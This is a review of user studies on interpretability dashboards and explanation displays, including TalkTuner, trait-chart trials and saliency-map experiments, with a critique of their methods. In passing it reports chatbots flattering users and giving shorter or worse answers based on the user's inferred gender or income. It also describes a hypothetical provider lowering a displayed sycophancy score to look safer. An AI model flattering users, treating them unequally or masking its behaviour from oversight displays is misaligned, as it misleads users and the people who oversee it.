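*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* reports a study in which 11 women and 8 men tried TalkTuner. All had used chatbots before and had at least a college degree. Nine had a doctorate, and 16 were students or researchers, so they were not typical chatbot users.

Each participant asked the chatbot for an outfit for a friend's birthday party, a travel itinerary and an exercise plan. They did one task in a plain chat window, one with a dashboard that only displayed the readings, and one with the full dashboard, which also let them change the readings. They thought aloud as they worked and gave a short interview at the end.

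Users liked the full dashboard. On a scale from 1 to 7, their wish to see the chatbot's assumptions in future averaged 6.11, and their wish to use the controls averaged 6.00. They were also more willing to use the full dashboard again than the plain window (p < .05, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference). But they filled in questionnaires only after using the plain window and the full dashboard, so the ratings can't separate the effect of seeing the readings from the effect of being able to change them.

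Chen and colleagues checked the dashboard's readings for age, gender and education against what participants said about themselves, but did not ask about socioeconomic status. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard was right 78% of the time. Averaged over all turns, including early ones with little text to draw on, it was right 70.4% of the time for men and 58.6% for women. Accuracy rose steadily during the conversation for men but improved comparatively little for women.

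Six women had conversations of more than four turns, and the dashboard showed three of them as men. One had asked for camping ideas, one had said she enjoyed outdoor activities, and one had said she owned no dresses. Chen and colleagues caution that the sample is small and that the difference between men and women may not be statistically significant.

#### Right about the user or right about the model?

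The 78% measures how often the dashboard matched the user. A faithful dashboard has to match the chatbot's internal representation of the user, which may itself be wrong. One participant, a man who had not mentioned his gender, saw that the dashboard showed him as female. This counts as an error in the accuracy figures, but it was apparently a correct reading of the chatbot, which was suggesting dresses to him. The dashboard helped him understand why it was doing so. Chen and colleagues saw several cases in which a reading was wrong about the user but matched the chatbot's behavior.

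A probe could also display "male" for a man whom the chatbot is treating as a woman, if it picks up enough from his wording. The reading would count as accurate, but it wouldn't explain to him why the chatbot suggested dresses.

The lower accuracy for women is hard to interpret because the figures would look the same whether the stereotype was in the chatbot or in the probe. If the chatbot really classified women who like camping as men, the dashboard exposed the chatbot's stereotype. If the chatbot had their gender right, the error came from the probe, possibly because the synthetic conversations used to train it may have contained few women who camp.

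The chatbot's replies can help to tell the cases apart, as the dresses did, but earlier replies can also affect the reading, because the activations that the probe reads can carry information from the whole conversation. Once the chatbot has suggested a dress, the word "dress" may push the reading towards "female". The steering experiments, in which changing the activations changed the answers, are stronger evidence that the chatbot uses something like the displayed attributes.

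#### What participants based their trust on

Ten of the 19 participants linked their trust in the chatbot to whether the dashboard described them correctly. One said a correct reading increased their trust because the chatbot had "a correct opinion on me". This makes some sense for personal advice, provided the dashboard accurately shows the model's internal state, since a chatbot that misjudges the user will probably recommend the wrong clothes. But a correct description of the user is a poor guide to whether the chatbot's facts are right, because a chatbot can correctly identify someone's age and education and still invent a ferry timetable.

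Nearly half of the participants used the controls to find biased answers, by changing a reading and comparing the results. One had asked for a ten-day trip to the Maldives, and when he set his socioeconomic status to low, the chatbot planned eight days. Three participants got longer or more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Some participants trusted the chatbot less after seeing more of it. One woman, who had also found the answers better with the male setting, said it made her sad that those settings "didn't actually match my profile".

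These discoveries only suggest where the chatbot may be biased. Pinning a reading pushes the chatbot's activations strongly, so it may have treated the user less differently before she touched the control. A chatbot that draws its words at random can also give the same user two different itineraries, so researchers would have to repeat the comparison many times to establish a bias. Still, the participants found some possible biases that Chen and colleagues had not expected, including the shortened holiday.

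Five participants found it uncomfortable to see what the chatbot had inferred about them, and seven worried about privacy, for example that companies could use such profiles for advertising. One participant pointed out that a person with little money might not enjoy having to set the socioeconomic reading to "low" by hand. Yet some of the same people preferred to know. One woman said that if the chatbot was always going to have such a model of her, she would rather see and adjust it than have it hidden.

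### Neural Transparency: more trust, same chatbots

For *Neural Transparency*, Karny and colleagues recruited 80 people in the United States through Prolific, a website for finding research participants. Each wrote a system prompt for a companion chatbot that would give emotional support in difficult times. They then predicted how strongly the chatbot would show each of eight traits, and answered questions about how much they trusted it and how well they could foresee unintended behaviour.

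The two groups saw different screens only after this. One group of 42 saw the sunburst chart of trait scores computed from their prompt, and the others saw a list of the traits with definitions. Everyone then had ten minutes to chat with the chatbot they had created and could go back to rewrite the prompt. Afterward, they answered the questions about trust and foresight again.

#### Misjudging 11 of 15 traits

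Karny and colleagues compared the predictions with the chart's scores, counting the two ends of each trait separately, which made 16 comparisons across eight traits. They dropped "toxic" because no prompt produced a positive score for it. On 11 of the remaining 15, the average prediction differed significantly from the average score. Participants expected their chatbots to be more empathetic, encouraging, factual, honest, funny and casual than the scores indicated, and less sycophantic, formal and serious. The researchers call this an optimism bias. Participants also expected their chatbots to be slightly less respectful and slightly more antisocial than the scores indicated.

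For all 15 traits, participants who predicted a higher level of the trait tended to get a chatbot that scored higher on it. The correlation for empathy was 0.68, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Participants had a fair idea of which prompts would produce more empathy, but they misjudged how much.

The size of that error depends on how the answers are converted to the chart's scale. Participants answered from 0 to 10, with 5 as neutral, so a 9 for empathy became 0.8 on the chart's scale. But the chart's scores are relative to the strongest score from the designers' test prompts, which participants had not seen when they answered. The converted answers also moved in steps of 0.2, and Karny and colleagues acknowledge that this coarse scale may have made the predictions look more extreme than they were.

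Six of the 11 errors also come from only three disagreements, each counted twice. "Honest" and "sycophantic" are opposite ends of one scale, so if people rate their chatbots as more honest than the scores indicate, they will seem to overestimate "honest" and underestimate "sycophantic". The same applies to funny and serious, and to casual and formal. A misplaced zero point on those three scales would produce this pattern even if the participants had judged their chatbots perfectly.

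The study also can't show whether the chart corrects such errors. Participants made their predictions before anyone saw the chart and made no new ones afterwards. They later reported only how well they thought they could predict unintended behaviour, and the two groups gave similar answers.

#### Where did the extra trust come from?

Participants who saw the chart rated it helpful (5.98 out of 7) and wanted to see it again (6.05), but they did not act differently. They submitted an average of 1.64 different prompts, compared with 1.58 in the other group, and their final chatbots had similar scores on every trait. Karny and colleagues suggest that the task was too easy, since most sensible prompts produce an acceptable support companion, and that people need more than one session to learn to use the chart. The set-up also discouraged revision, because changing the prompt erased the conversation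 and participants had only ten minutes to chat.

At the end, users' trust in the chatbot averaged 5.60 out of 7 with the chart and 5.13 without it (p = .042). On their project page, Karny and colleagues state that the interface "significantly increased user trust", but the rest of their data makes this doubtful. The chart group already reported somewhat more trust before seeing the chart, though this difference could easily be chance (p = .193). If the chart had raised trust, the effect should appear in the change from before to after, but that change did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .437).

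The result was also the only one of ten comparisons between the groups' questionnaire answers with a p-value below the usual threshold of .05. With ten independent comparisons and no real effects, the chance of at least one such result is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. These ten are not fully independent, because some are changes in the same answers, so 40% is only a rough guide. A common correction for ten comparisons would require p below .005.

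If the chart did raise trust, one interpretation is that participants saw evidence that their prompts changed something measurable inside the model. Karny and colleagues favor this explanation because participants trusted the chatbot more without feeling better able to predict it, which they take to mean that the chart did not make people overconfident. They call this view of the process procedural transparency and argue that it supports informed consent.

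The same results also fit the view that the extra trust was unearned. The two groups had built chatbots with similar scores, so the chart group's chatbots did not merit more trust. The study also did not test whether participants understood the process they had supposedly seen. Comparing participants within the chart group would be one way to decide between the two readings. If people used the chart to judge their chatbot, those whose charts showed sycophancy should have trusted it less than those whose charts showed honesty. If trust rose whatever the chart showed, the presence of a chart would explain the increase.

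At least one participant treated the chart as a warning. This person had asked for truth and honesty in the prompt, noticed that the chart showed little weight on either, and then saw the chatbot present false information. Another participant was proud that the character had followed the prompt exactly.

### The 2026 trial: do people judge the chatbot better?

In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation*, Karny and colleagues asked people for their judgements while a chart was in view, unlike in the earlier study. They recruited 246 people in the United States, again through Prolific, and gave each person two chatbot sessions, one with an obedient, formal assistant and the other with a bold character willing to play any role. The order of the sessions varied between participants.

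Nobody saw a chart in the first session, which measured how well each person judged a chatbot unaided. For the second, Karny and colleagues assigned participants at random to one of three groups:

- 81 people again saw only a list of the six traits and their meanings.
- 85 saw a fixed sunburst, computed from the system prompt.
- 80 saw the live sunburst with its drift panel.

Participants began each session by reading the system prompt and rating the chatbot on the six traits from −10 to +10. They then chatted with it for ten minutes and rated it again on how it had behaved over the whole conversation. In the second session, the two chart groups had the sunburst next to the form when they made their first rating.

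#### How the trial measured error

Karny and colleagues divided each rating by 10 to match the scale of the trait scores, which runs from −1 to 1. They then calculated the root mean squared error over the six traits:

error = √( (d₁² + d₂² + ... + d₆²) / 6 )

Here d₁ is the difference between the participant's rating and the model's score for the first trait, and so on. A participant who is off by 0.6 on every trait has an error of 0.6, and so does one who is off by 0.2 on five traits and 1.4 on the sixth, because squaring gives large misses more weight.

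Karny and colleagues compared participants' first rating with the scores computed from the system prompt. They compared the second rating with those same initial scores, the scores at the end of the conversation, and the average over all turns. They think the average best matches what they had asked participants to judge.

In the first session, participants' errors were typically between 0.6 and 0.7, and they got the direction of a trait right only about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. Errors were larger for the role-playing character than for the assistant. After participants talked to the chatbot, their average error, measured against the same initial scores, rose from 0.57 to 0.63 for the assistant and from 0.63 to 0.71 for the character.

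#### What the charts changed

The effects below are values of Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average errors divided by the typical spread among individuals. A negative value means the group named first made smaller errors.

| Rating | Compared with | Either chart against no chart | Live chart against fixed chart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the chat | Initial scores | −0.49 | No significant difference |
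| After the chat | Initial scores | −0.34 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Final scores | −0.35 | No significant difference |
| After the chat | Average scores | −0.36 | −0.32 |

A d of −0.36 is a modest effect. If errors follow a bell curve, a random participant with a chart would have a smaller error than a random participant without one about 60% of the time. When people rated the whole conversation, the chart helped mostly in sessions with the role-playing character, where they had more room to improve.

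The case for a live chart over a fixed one depends on one result out of four (p = .037). Karny and colleagues had reasons for treating that comparison as the most important, but they did not register the choice publicly before collecting the data, and they say future replications should. People with the live chart reported looking at it more often but found it less clear than the fixed one (0.60 against 1.15 on a scale from −3 to 3).

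The charts brought participants' ratings closer to the scores, but they made no significant difference to how often people got the direction of a trait right (p = .67), such as whether the chatbot leaned towards sycophancy or honesty.

#### Confidence and trust

Participants rated how well they could predict the chatbot and how much they trusted it, before and after the two sessions. In the group without a chart, confidence in predicting the chatbot rose by 0.41 points on a seven-point scale (p = .046) and trust rose by 0.27 points (p = .014). Neither chart group showed such an increase. Karny and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the charts temper overconfidence, because people who saw one recognised how hard the chatbot was to predict.

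That is plausible, but the reported tests don't establish it. One group's change was distinguishable from zero and the others' changes were not, which can happen even when the groups barely differ. For example, a rise in confidence of 0.41 in one group could be significant while a rise of 0.30 in another was not. To show that the charts held confidence down, Karny and colleagues would have to compare the changes directly, and they report no such test.

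The two studies also had opposite results for trust. In the 2025 study, the group with the chart ended up trusting the chatbot more, while in the 2026 study, trust rose in the group without one. Neither result is strong, and the tasks differed. Participants in the 2025 study had built the chatbot themselves and might have been pleased to see their design confirmed. Together, the studies don't show that displaying internal traits generally raises or lowers trust.

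### The display supplies its own answer key

The trial scored participants against the numbers the chart displays, so a participant who copied the chart would get a good score even if the chart was wrong. Suppose a chatbot flatters the user throughout, but its sycophancy score is −0.4, which the chart shows as "honest". A participant who copies −0.4 from the chart has no error on that trait, while one who notices the flattery and answers +0.6 is off by 1.0, giving an overall error of 0.41 even if the other five ratings are perfect. The trial would count the first participant as better calibrated, although the second understood the chatbot better.

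The largest effect in the table, −0.49, was for participants' first rating, when copying was easiest because the sunburst next to the form displayed the scores that Karny and colleagues would compare the rating with. An improvement there shows that people can read a chart and transfer some of its information to a form. That is useful to know about a new kind of display, but it doesn't show whether participants could predict what the chatbot would do.

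Karny and colleagues reply that the improvement "was not simply a matter of having more information from the interaction". They point out that people without a chart became more confident despite little or no gain in accuracy, which suggests that ordinary chatting creates misleading intuitions. This may be true, but evidence about people without a chart doesn't show how the people with one arrived at their ratings.

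Their better defence is their original reason for using activations as the reference. They argue that a model might be disposed to go along with a user's biases without showing it in its words. Human judges who read only the text would miss this, so their ratings would be a poor reference too. But this argument justifies the scoring only if the trait scores measure such hidden dispositions correctly, which the validation did not test.

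#### Did participants simply copy the chart?

The trial's results suggest that most people shown a live chart did not use it, at least after the chat. Anyone who copied the last live chart would have got the direction of every trait right, yet the live group was not significantly better at this than people who had seen no chart. When Karny and colleagues measured errors against the final scores, the live group's errors were not smaller than the fixed-chart group's, although only the live group had seen those scores.

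Errors shrank even though people got no better at judging the direction of the traits, possibly because the charts led them to give less extreme ratings. Suppose a chatbot's six scores are all 0.3 in size, some positive and some negative. A participant who rates every trait at 0.6 in size and gets half the directions wrong is off by 0.3 on three traits and 0.9 on the other three. The overall error is 0.67, close to what participants scored in the first session. If the same person sees that the chart's bars are short and rates every trait at 0.3 in size instead, the overall error falls to 0.42, even with half the directions still wrong. Leaving every slider at zero would lower it further, to 0.3.

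People in the chart groups may therefore have learned how long the bars usually are. This would help them understand the chatbot only if the length of a bar means something outside the designers' simulations.

Karny and colleagues take the 52% from the first session as a sign that people are bad at judging chatbots, but the scores used as correct answers may be partly at fault. The participants had read the system prompt and talked to the chatbot for ten minutes, and the questions included whether it was respectful or toxic. If people do no better than chance on such questions, the scores may not match what the questions ask. By the trial's measure, the participant whose supportive chatbot kept a negative empathy score was wrong to call it empathetic, but most readers of that conversation would probably have done the same. Similarly, the rise in error after the chat could mean either that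 the conversation misled people about the chatbot or that they learned something about its behaviour that the scores do not capture.

Ratings of the transcripts by people who had not seen any chart would show which interpretation is closer to the truth. These raters could miss a disposition that the text conceals, but such a disposition matters to a user only if it eventually affects what the chatbot does. The trial could therefore also have asked participants to predict the chatbot's reply to a new message, then checked their predictions against the reply. Giving a fourth group a chart from someone else's conversation would have shown how much of the improvement comes from seeing short bars of any kind.

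Karny and colleagues warn that a chatbot provider could lower the displayed level of sycophancy to make its product look safer, and that users may come to rely on the display to judge how the model behaves. If the provider then ran this trial and measured users' errors against the altered numbers, users who believed the display would have smaller errors than users who noticed the flattery, and the provider could report that its dashboard had improved calibration.

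## Do people read these displays correctly?

Karny and colleagues used the numbers on their chart as the correct answers, so their trial couldn't show whether people who agreed with the chart understood the chatbot. In studies of other displays, researchers can usually check answers independently by asking participants what a network will do and then running the network. Most of these studies used static displays of image classifiers and date from 2020 to 2023.

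### Four ways to measure understanding

Researchers can ask people to predict a model's output for a new input, how strongly one unit will respond to it, or how that response will change when someone alters the input. They can also ask people whether they understand. According to *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020), Doshi-Velez and Kim introduced such prediction tasks in 2017 under the name "forward simulation".

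A prediction score means little without two comparisons. One is the *chance level*, the score from guessing, which is 50% with two options and about 33% with three. The other is the score of people who do the same task without the display. If a classifier recognises 95% of cat photos, anyone who knows what a cat looks like can predict its answers to those photos 95% of the time, without learning anything about the network.

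Asking people whether they understand a display is the weakest measure, because they can't get the answer wrong. Someone who misreads a heat map may be as satisfied with it as someone who reads it correctly. In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues reported that 65 people found heat maps more sufficient and trustworthy when they came from image classifiers that had adversarial training and an added smoothing step. People may just prefer tidier maps. On ImageNette, a set of photographs, the classifier was 66.6% accurate after this training, compared with 96.3% after normal training. Anyone who took the tidier map as a sign of a more accurate classifier would have been wrong, and their ratings would not have shown it.

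### Which photograph activates the unit?

Borowski and colleagues tested whether people can predict the activity of single channels in InceptionV1, an image classifier. They compared two ways of showing what a channel responds to: synthetic pictures made by feature visualisation, and real photographs that strongly activate the channel. They had intended the photographs only as a baseline.

Each participant saw nine pictures that activated a channel strongly and nine that activated it very little, and had to pick which of two new photographs activated it more. The ten people in the main experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic reference pictures, 92% with real photographs as references, and close to the chance level of 50% with no references. With reference photographs, they also answered 3.7 seconds faster and were more often highly confident when they were right.

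In a second experiment, with 23 people, participants again scored higher with photographs (91%) than with synthetic pictures (72%). When they saw only one strongly activating picture, they scored 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic picture. Showing nine pictures instead of one tended to help, and so did including pictures that barely activate the channel. A feature page for a language model might therefore be easier to read if it also showed text that leaves the feature inactive.

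One objection is that real photographs had an advantage because the test pictures were also real photographs. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on natural inputs. This is a good reply for dashboards, whose users supply ordinary photographs or text. But participants could have picked the right photograph because it resembled the examples overall, without knowing which part of it the channel responded to.

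Participants could have chosen correctly without being able to name what they had recognised. Borowski and colleagues say they were often surprised by correct choices and could not tell how participants had made them. When participants rated how intuitive the synthetic pictures were, their ratings varied widely. A score of 92% therefore shows that people can match pictures, which is easier than writing an accurate label for the channel.

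### Which part of the photograph matters?

Supporters of synthetic pictures claim that these pictures isolate what causes a unit to respond. In photographs, a dog's eye usually appears with the rest of the dog's face, so a viewer can't tell which of them the unit is responding to. A synthetic picture might show only the eye. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested this claim in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) by asking people to predict how covering part of a photograph would change a unit's response.

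Researchers took a photograph that strongly activated a channel and made two copies, each with a square patch in a different place. They put one patch where it lowered the activation most and the other where it lowered the activation least. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the channel more. If the channel detects dogs' eyes, a patch over the eyes should lower the activation much more than one over the tail.

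Zimmermann and colleagues recruited 50 online workers for each of five conditions. One group saw synthetic pictures, one saw photographs, and one saw a mix of both. A fourth saw photographs with everything blurred except the most important patch, and the fifth saw no reference pictures. The main results appear below, next to those of the earlier experiment.

| Reference pictures | Which photograph activates the channel more? | Which covered copy activates the channel more? |
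|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 82% | 68% |
| Real photographs | 92% | 66–67% |
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Chance level | 50% | 50% |

Synthetic pictures gave no significant advantage over photographs, the mixture or the blurred versions. Every kind of reference picture helped, but only by about 6 to 8 percentage points. Participants who saw no reference pictures were still right 60% of the time, probably because a patch over the main object is more likely to matter than one over the sky. Zimmermann and colleagues found that choosing the copy in which the main object was least covered gives 63% accuracy.

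Some of the low scores have causes other than misreading. In some trials the two patches had similar effects on the channel, so even a person who understood the channel well might have struggled to choose. Accuracy tended to rise as the difference between the effects grew. It also varied greatly between channels, and was high for one that seemed to respond to a yellow and black pattern. The patches had a fixed size and shape, so they could not always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered.

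### Larger networks and less extreme pictures

Larger networks might be easier to read, because they have room to give each concept its own unit. Cammarata similarly argues that neurons in language models become narrower and easier to recognise as the models grow. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, looked for this effect in nine image models. The smallest, GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1), had 6.8 million parameters, and the largest had 89 million. Some had trained on about 1 million pictures and others on 400 million.

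Zimmermann and colleagues had more than 1,900 online workers do the photograph task from Borowski and colleagues' experiment on a total of 767 units. With real photographs as references, the workers scored about 80% for every model, and none of the newer models was easier to read than GoogLeNet. Synthetic pictures were less helpful than photographs for every model tested with both, and scores with synthetic pictures seemed to be lower for models that were better at classifying. Adversarial training made the synthetic pictures more useful, but still far less useful than photographs.

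The findings of Zimmermann and colleagues are evidence against the idea that scale alone makes units readable, at least in image models. Cammarata's evidence comes from language models hundreds or thousands of times larger, so their findings don't refute him. He also judged the neurons with the help of AI tools, whereas they measured what ordinary people could predict.

The 80% also depends on an easy test, in which one photograph activates the unit as strongly as any in the collection and the other as little as any. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test on two of the models with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile of activation. Accuracy fell sharply when the references were photographs and came close to 50% when they were synthetic pictures. Accuracy fell further as the test photographs became less extreme. Units that people read well in the easy test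 were not always readable in the harder ones.

The harder tests are more relevant to a live display, because ordinary inputs rarely activate a unit as strongly as the examples on its feature page. These experiments suggest that people who learn a unit's meaning from its strongest examples will often misjudge weaker ones. Researchers would have to repeat the test with text to find out whether this also holds for language models.

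### From a few features to the model's answer

Even a reader who understands several units may be unable to predict the output, because it depends on many other units. Wong, Santurkar and Mądry (2021), in *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks*, studied this with an image classifier whose last layer scores each class by adding up weighted features. The normal layer combines 2,048 features for every class. Wong and colleagues also built a version that uses only about 20 to 30 per class and is slightly less accurate.

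In one study, online workers saw visualisations of five features that a classifier used for one class, along with the weight of each. They then chose which of three photographs the classifier had given the highest probability for that class. The class was not named, so workers could not succeed by recognising, say, a quill. They were right 63% of the time for the version of the classifier with few features and 36% of the time for the normal version, where chance would be 33%.

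The workers who saw the normal version may have scored 36% because they were shown too few of its features. Five features can cover much of a decision that depends on 20, but little of one that depends on 2,048. When Wong and colleagues restricted one normal ImageNet classifier to its ten most heavily weighted features per class, its accuracy fell from 74% to 58%. The same restriction reduced the accuracy of the version with few features only from 72% to 70%. A dashboard that lists the five most active features out of thousands can likewise show readers only a small part of what a decision depends on, even if every label is correct.

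### Can people use heat maps to predict a classifier?

A heat map avoids the problem of too many units by showing one importance score per pixel. *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020) tested whether such maps help people predict what an image classifier will recognise. The 64 participants had technical backgrounds, though not necessarily in machine learning, and earned a bonus for each correct prediction.

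For each of 14 photographs, participants had to say whether the classifier would detect a cat or a horse. They could study 12 similar photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier had correctly detected the animal in six of these examples, missed it in three, and detected one that was not there in the other three. Half of the participants also saw heat maps for the 12 examples. Nobody saw a map for the photographs they had to judge, so they had to work out a general rule from the examples.

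Participants were right 60.7% of the time with heat maps and 55.1% without them (p = 0.045), where chance was 50%. Showing the classifier's numerical scores for the examples made no significant difference.

Participants predicted the classifier's correct detections much better than its errors. Across all groups, they predicted 79.4% of correct detections, but only 46.9% of the cases in which it detected an absent animal and 36.7% of those in which it missed one. The last two figures are below chance because participants expected the classifier to be right in 67.3% of cases, when it was right in only 42.9%. Assuming that it was always wrong would have scored 57.1%, more than the average participant without heat maps.

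Alqaraawi and colleagues chose many errors and photographs of medium difficulty, so these figures don't describe normal use. They also warn that their design wasn't suited to comparing successes with errors. Still, participants continued to expect the classifier to be right, even though it was wrong in half of the 12 examples beside each photograph.

The maps did change what people noticed. Alqaraawi and colleagues asked participants which features the classifier responded to, and divided the answers into things a map can highlight, such as legs and ears, and general properties, such as lighting or background. The first kind made up 83.9% of the answers from people who saw maps and 54.6% from people who did not. This shows that participants took information from the maps, but the maps may also have drawn their attention away from properties that a map can't show. For example, if the classifier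 missed a horse because the photograph was too dark, a map couldn't show that by highlighting a group of pixels. The maps usually highlighted very little for animals that the classifier had missed.

It is also hard to predict what a classifier will do from a highlighted area. In one photograph, the map highlighted lines beneath a train, which suggests that the classifier relies on rails. But the map does not show what else the classifier would treat as rails, or how much its score would fall without them, so a reader has to guess both.

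Participants were about as confident in their predictions with maps as without them, so asking how sure they felt would have missed the small improvement in accuracy. Other studies of explanations for a model's decisions have had mixed results. Borowski and colleagues reviewed the literature and found slightly more studies with positive effects than with inconclusive or negative ones.

### Do readers see the importance that a colour represents?

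On a text heat map, darker shading means a word has a higher importance score. In *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text*, Schuff and colleagues (2022) asked online workers how important the highlighted words were to a model. The workers' ratings also depended on properties unrelated to the score, including word length and sentence length. Their ratings changed as they saw more sentences, and the shading of other words in the sentence also affected them.

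If two words in a map have the same score and shade but different lengths, a reader may judge one to be more important, perhaps partly because the colour covers more of the screen when a word is long. People can therefore misread even a perfectly faithful map. Schuff and colleagues found distortions across several tasks, languages and display styles, although the distortions were not identical in each. They also tested two corrections that compensated for the effects of word length and repeated exposure.

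*Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (2023) repeated the test with 150 sentences from Wikipedia and scores from SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs. The original test, by Schuff and colleagues, used short restaurant reviews and scores from integrated gradients. Word length and the number of sentences a participant had already seen again affected the ratings. Capital letters and a word's grammatical role also affected them.

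These effects appeared even when the researchers replaced the SHAP scores with random numbers. Long words might matter more to some models, and readers would then be right to rate them higher. But random scores are unrelated to word length, so a consistent effect of length must come from the readers.

The follow-up also found that the shading of adjacent words affects how important a word seems. The effect depends on which side the neighbour is on and whether the two words belong to the same phrase. For example, if a review calls the food "not good", readers may combine the shading of the two words, even though each word has its own score.

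Both studies used static maps and lay readers. The same distortions may affect live displays that colour individual words, such as the one Obeso and colleagues built to highlight possibly invented names. For example, a long surname could seem more or less suspicious than a short date with the same score. Neither study tested this. Schuff and colleagues recommend testing each new combination of audience and task before relying on a display.

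### Do specialists read displays better than novices?

In their second experiment, Borowski and colleagues showed the same display to lay participants and to experts, who were familiar with neural networks for images or with feature visualisation. The researchers expected the two groups' scores to differ, but they found no significant difference (p = 0.44). With only 23 people, the experiment could have missed a moderate difference. The task also only required participants to find what several pictures had in common, which people can do without knowing how a network works.

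The harder task with covered photographs gave a similar result. Zimmermann and another of the task's designers answered the same questions as the online workers. Both knew the task thoroughly and had good reason to try hard, but Zimmermann and colleagues report that the two scored only 1% to 6% better than the workers. This small difference suggests that the pictures contained too little information for more knowledge and effort to help much.

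Specialists might have a greater advantage with displays that require technical knowledge, such as histograms or plots of importance scores. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists use two standard tools of this kind. Both tools explain models that make predictions from a table of data, and neither shows the inside of a neural network. In this study, the models predicted whether a person in 1994 US census data earned more than $50,000.

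Six of the data scientists used a *generalised additive model*, which adds up a separate effect for each column of the table and draws each effect as a curve. The other five used SHAP plots for a model built from decision trees. Everyone got a short tutorial. Kaur and colleagues planted common faults in the data and asked questions that hinted at them. For example, they changed the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, which made the predictions spike at that age, and then asked how age related to income.

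| Problem | Data scientists who identified it (of 11) |
|---|---|
| Data from 1994 may not fit the present | 10 |
| Possible improvements, based on 20 wrong predictions | 8 |
| False ages of 38 | 4 |
| The same information in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary ranges for working hours | 3 |
| Several names for the same type of employer | 1 |

Participants did best on the problem that least required the display, since anyone can guess that a model trained on data from 1994 may be out of date. At most four people identified each of the four faults in the data itself, even though the questions directed them to the right columns. Professional experience and a tutorial were not enough to make the faults obvious. Kaur and colleagues did not include a group without the tools, so the figures don't show whether the plots helped.

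Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and found that few could accurately describe what the plots showed. Many were inclined to deploy the model even after noticing something suspicious or seeing explanations that the researchers had altered to make no sense. More experienced data scientists were less inclined to do so, which suggests that experience may do more to make people cautious than to help them find a specific fault.

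Experts and novices may also differ in how they act on the same display. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe a study by Feng and Boyd-Graber in which people answered trivia questions with help from an AI system. Experts and novices trusted and used its explanations differently. This difference in use doesn't establish that either group understood the display better.

### Tests from 2025 and 2026

More recent displays often add written descriptions, which should spare readers from interpreting pictures. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that describes the channels behind an image classifier's answer. The system finds the five channels most relevant to the answer. For each one, it makes a heat map that highlights part of the photograph and collects other pictures for which that channel was most relevant. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o then names what these pictures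 have in common and explains how this relates to the highlighted area.

Twenty-one volunteers rated the results for eight photographs. In 78% of responses, they agreed that the description fitted a pattern in the example pictures. In only 61% did they agree that it identified the highlighted areas in the original photograph; they disagreed in 26% and were unsure in 13%. Agreement was 85% for the most relevant channel but 52% to 58% for the other four.

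Kůr and colleagues asked volunteers whether a description and a map fitted together. There was no correct answer to compare with the responses, so the 61% figure does not measure how often people read the maps correctly. A volunteer who disagreed might have misread the map, but the description might also have been wrong, or the map might have highlighted the wrong area.

In one of the system's own examples, the network classified a photograph as a cheeseburger, and GPT-4o named one channel "wooden cylindrical objects arranged in parallel or patterns". The map highlighted French fries. GPT-4o explained that fries are shaped like wooden sticks and often accompany a cheeseburger. This may be what happened in the network, but a capable writer could produce a similar story for many combinations of pictures. Volunteers could judge only whether the explanation sounded reasonable. Kůr and colleagues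 could have tested the volunteers' understanding by asking whether the network would still answer "cheeseburger" without the fries.

Recent evidence on language models is even less direct. The 2026 trial of live trait charts had no independent correct answers to check people's readings against, and Kerrigan and colleagues' pilot of a feature display collected only opinions.

None of these studies tested whether lay people can read the feature page of a language model. The test for photographs could easily be adapted to do this. A participant would study a feature's page, then choose which of two new sentences activates the feature more. Zimmermann and colleagues estimated in 2023 that testing all of GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. At the same rate, testing all 458,752 MLP neurons in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct would cost about $1.6 million. But a random sample would be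 enough to estimate how well people do on average.

The closest evidence is a blind test by Tian and colleagues. Judges could not tell most of the texts that had failed to activate a feature from genuine examples of texts that did. If the judges had used those examples to predict the feature's activity, they would have been wrong about most of these texts, even though they understood the examples well. The researchers chose the texts because they hadn't activated the feature, so the result doesn't show how often a reader would be wrong about ordinary text.

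## Does seeing inside a model make people trust it too much, and what reduces that?

A display can change how much people trust a model whether or not they read it correctly. Someone might misread a heat map and still reject the classifier's wrong answers, or read it correctly and accept them all. Most experiments on this question used static explanations, and several used systems that showed nothing from inside a network.

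### Measuring over-reliance

Questionnaires measure stated trust, while over-reliance is a rate that researchers calculate from people's decisions:

over-reliance = wrong outputs accepted / all wrong outputs

Someone who rejects every output has an over-reliance rate of zero but gains nothing from the model. The rate is therefore informative only alongside the share of correct outputs the person accepts. The difference between the two is a simple measure of *discrimination*, the ability to tell correct outputs from wrong ones.

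Suppose a classifier labels 100 reviews as positive or negative and gets 80 right. Adding an explanation makes readers more willing to accept every label:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct labels accepted | 56 of 80 (70%) | 68 of 80 (85%) |
| Wrong labels accepted | 8 of 20 (40%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| Gap between the two rates | 30 points | 30 points |
| Correct final decisions | 68 | 77 |

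Trust and over-reliance have both risen, and readers are no better at spotting errors. They still make more correct decisions because the classifier is usually right. With only two labels, rejecting a wrong label leaves the right one, so correct decisions total 56 + 12 = 68 in the first column and 68 + 9 = 77 in the second.

If an explanation raises both acceptance rates by Δ, and the model is right with probability p, the share of correct decisions changes by

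Δp − Δ(1 − p) = Δ(2p − 1)

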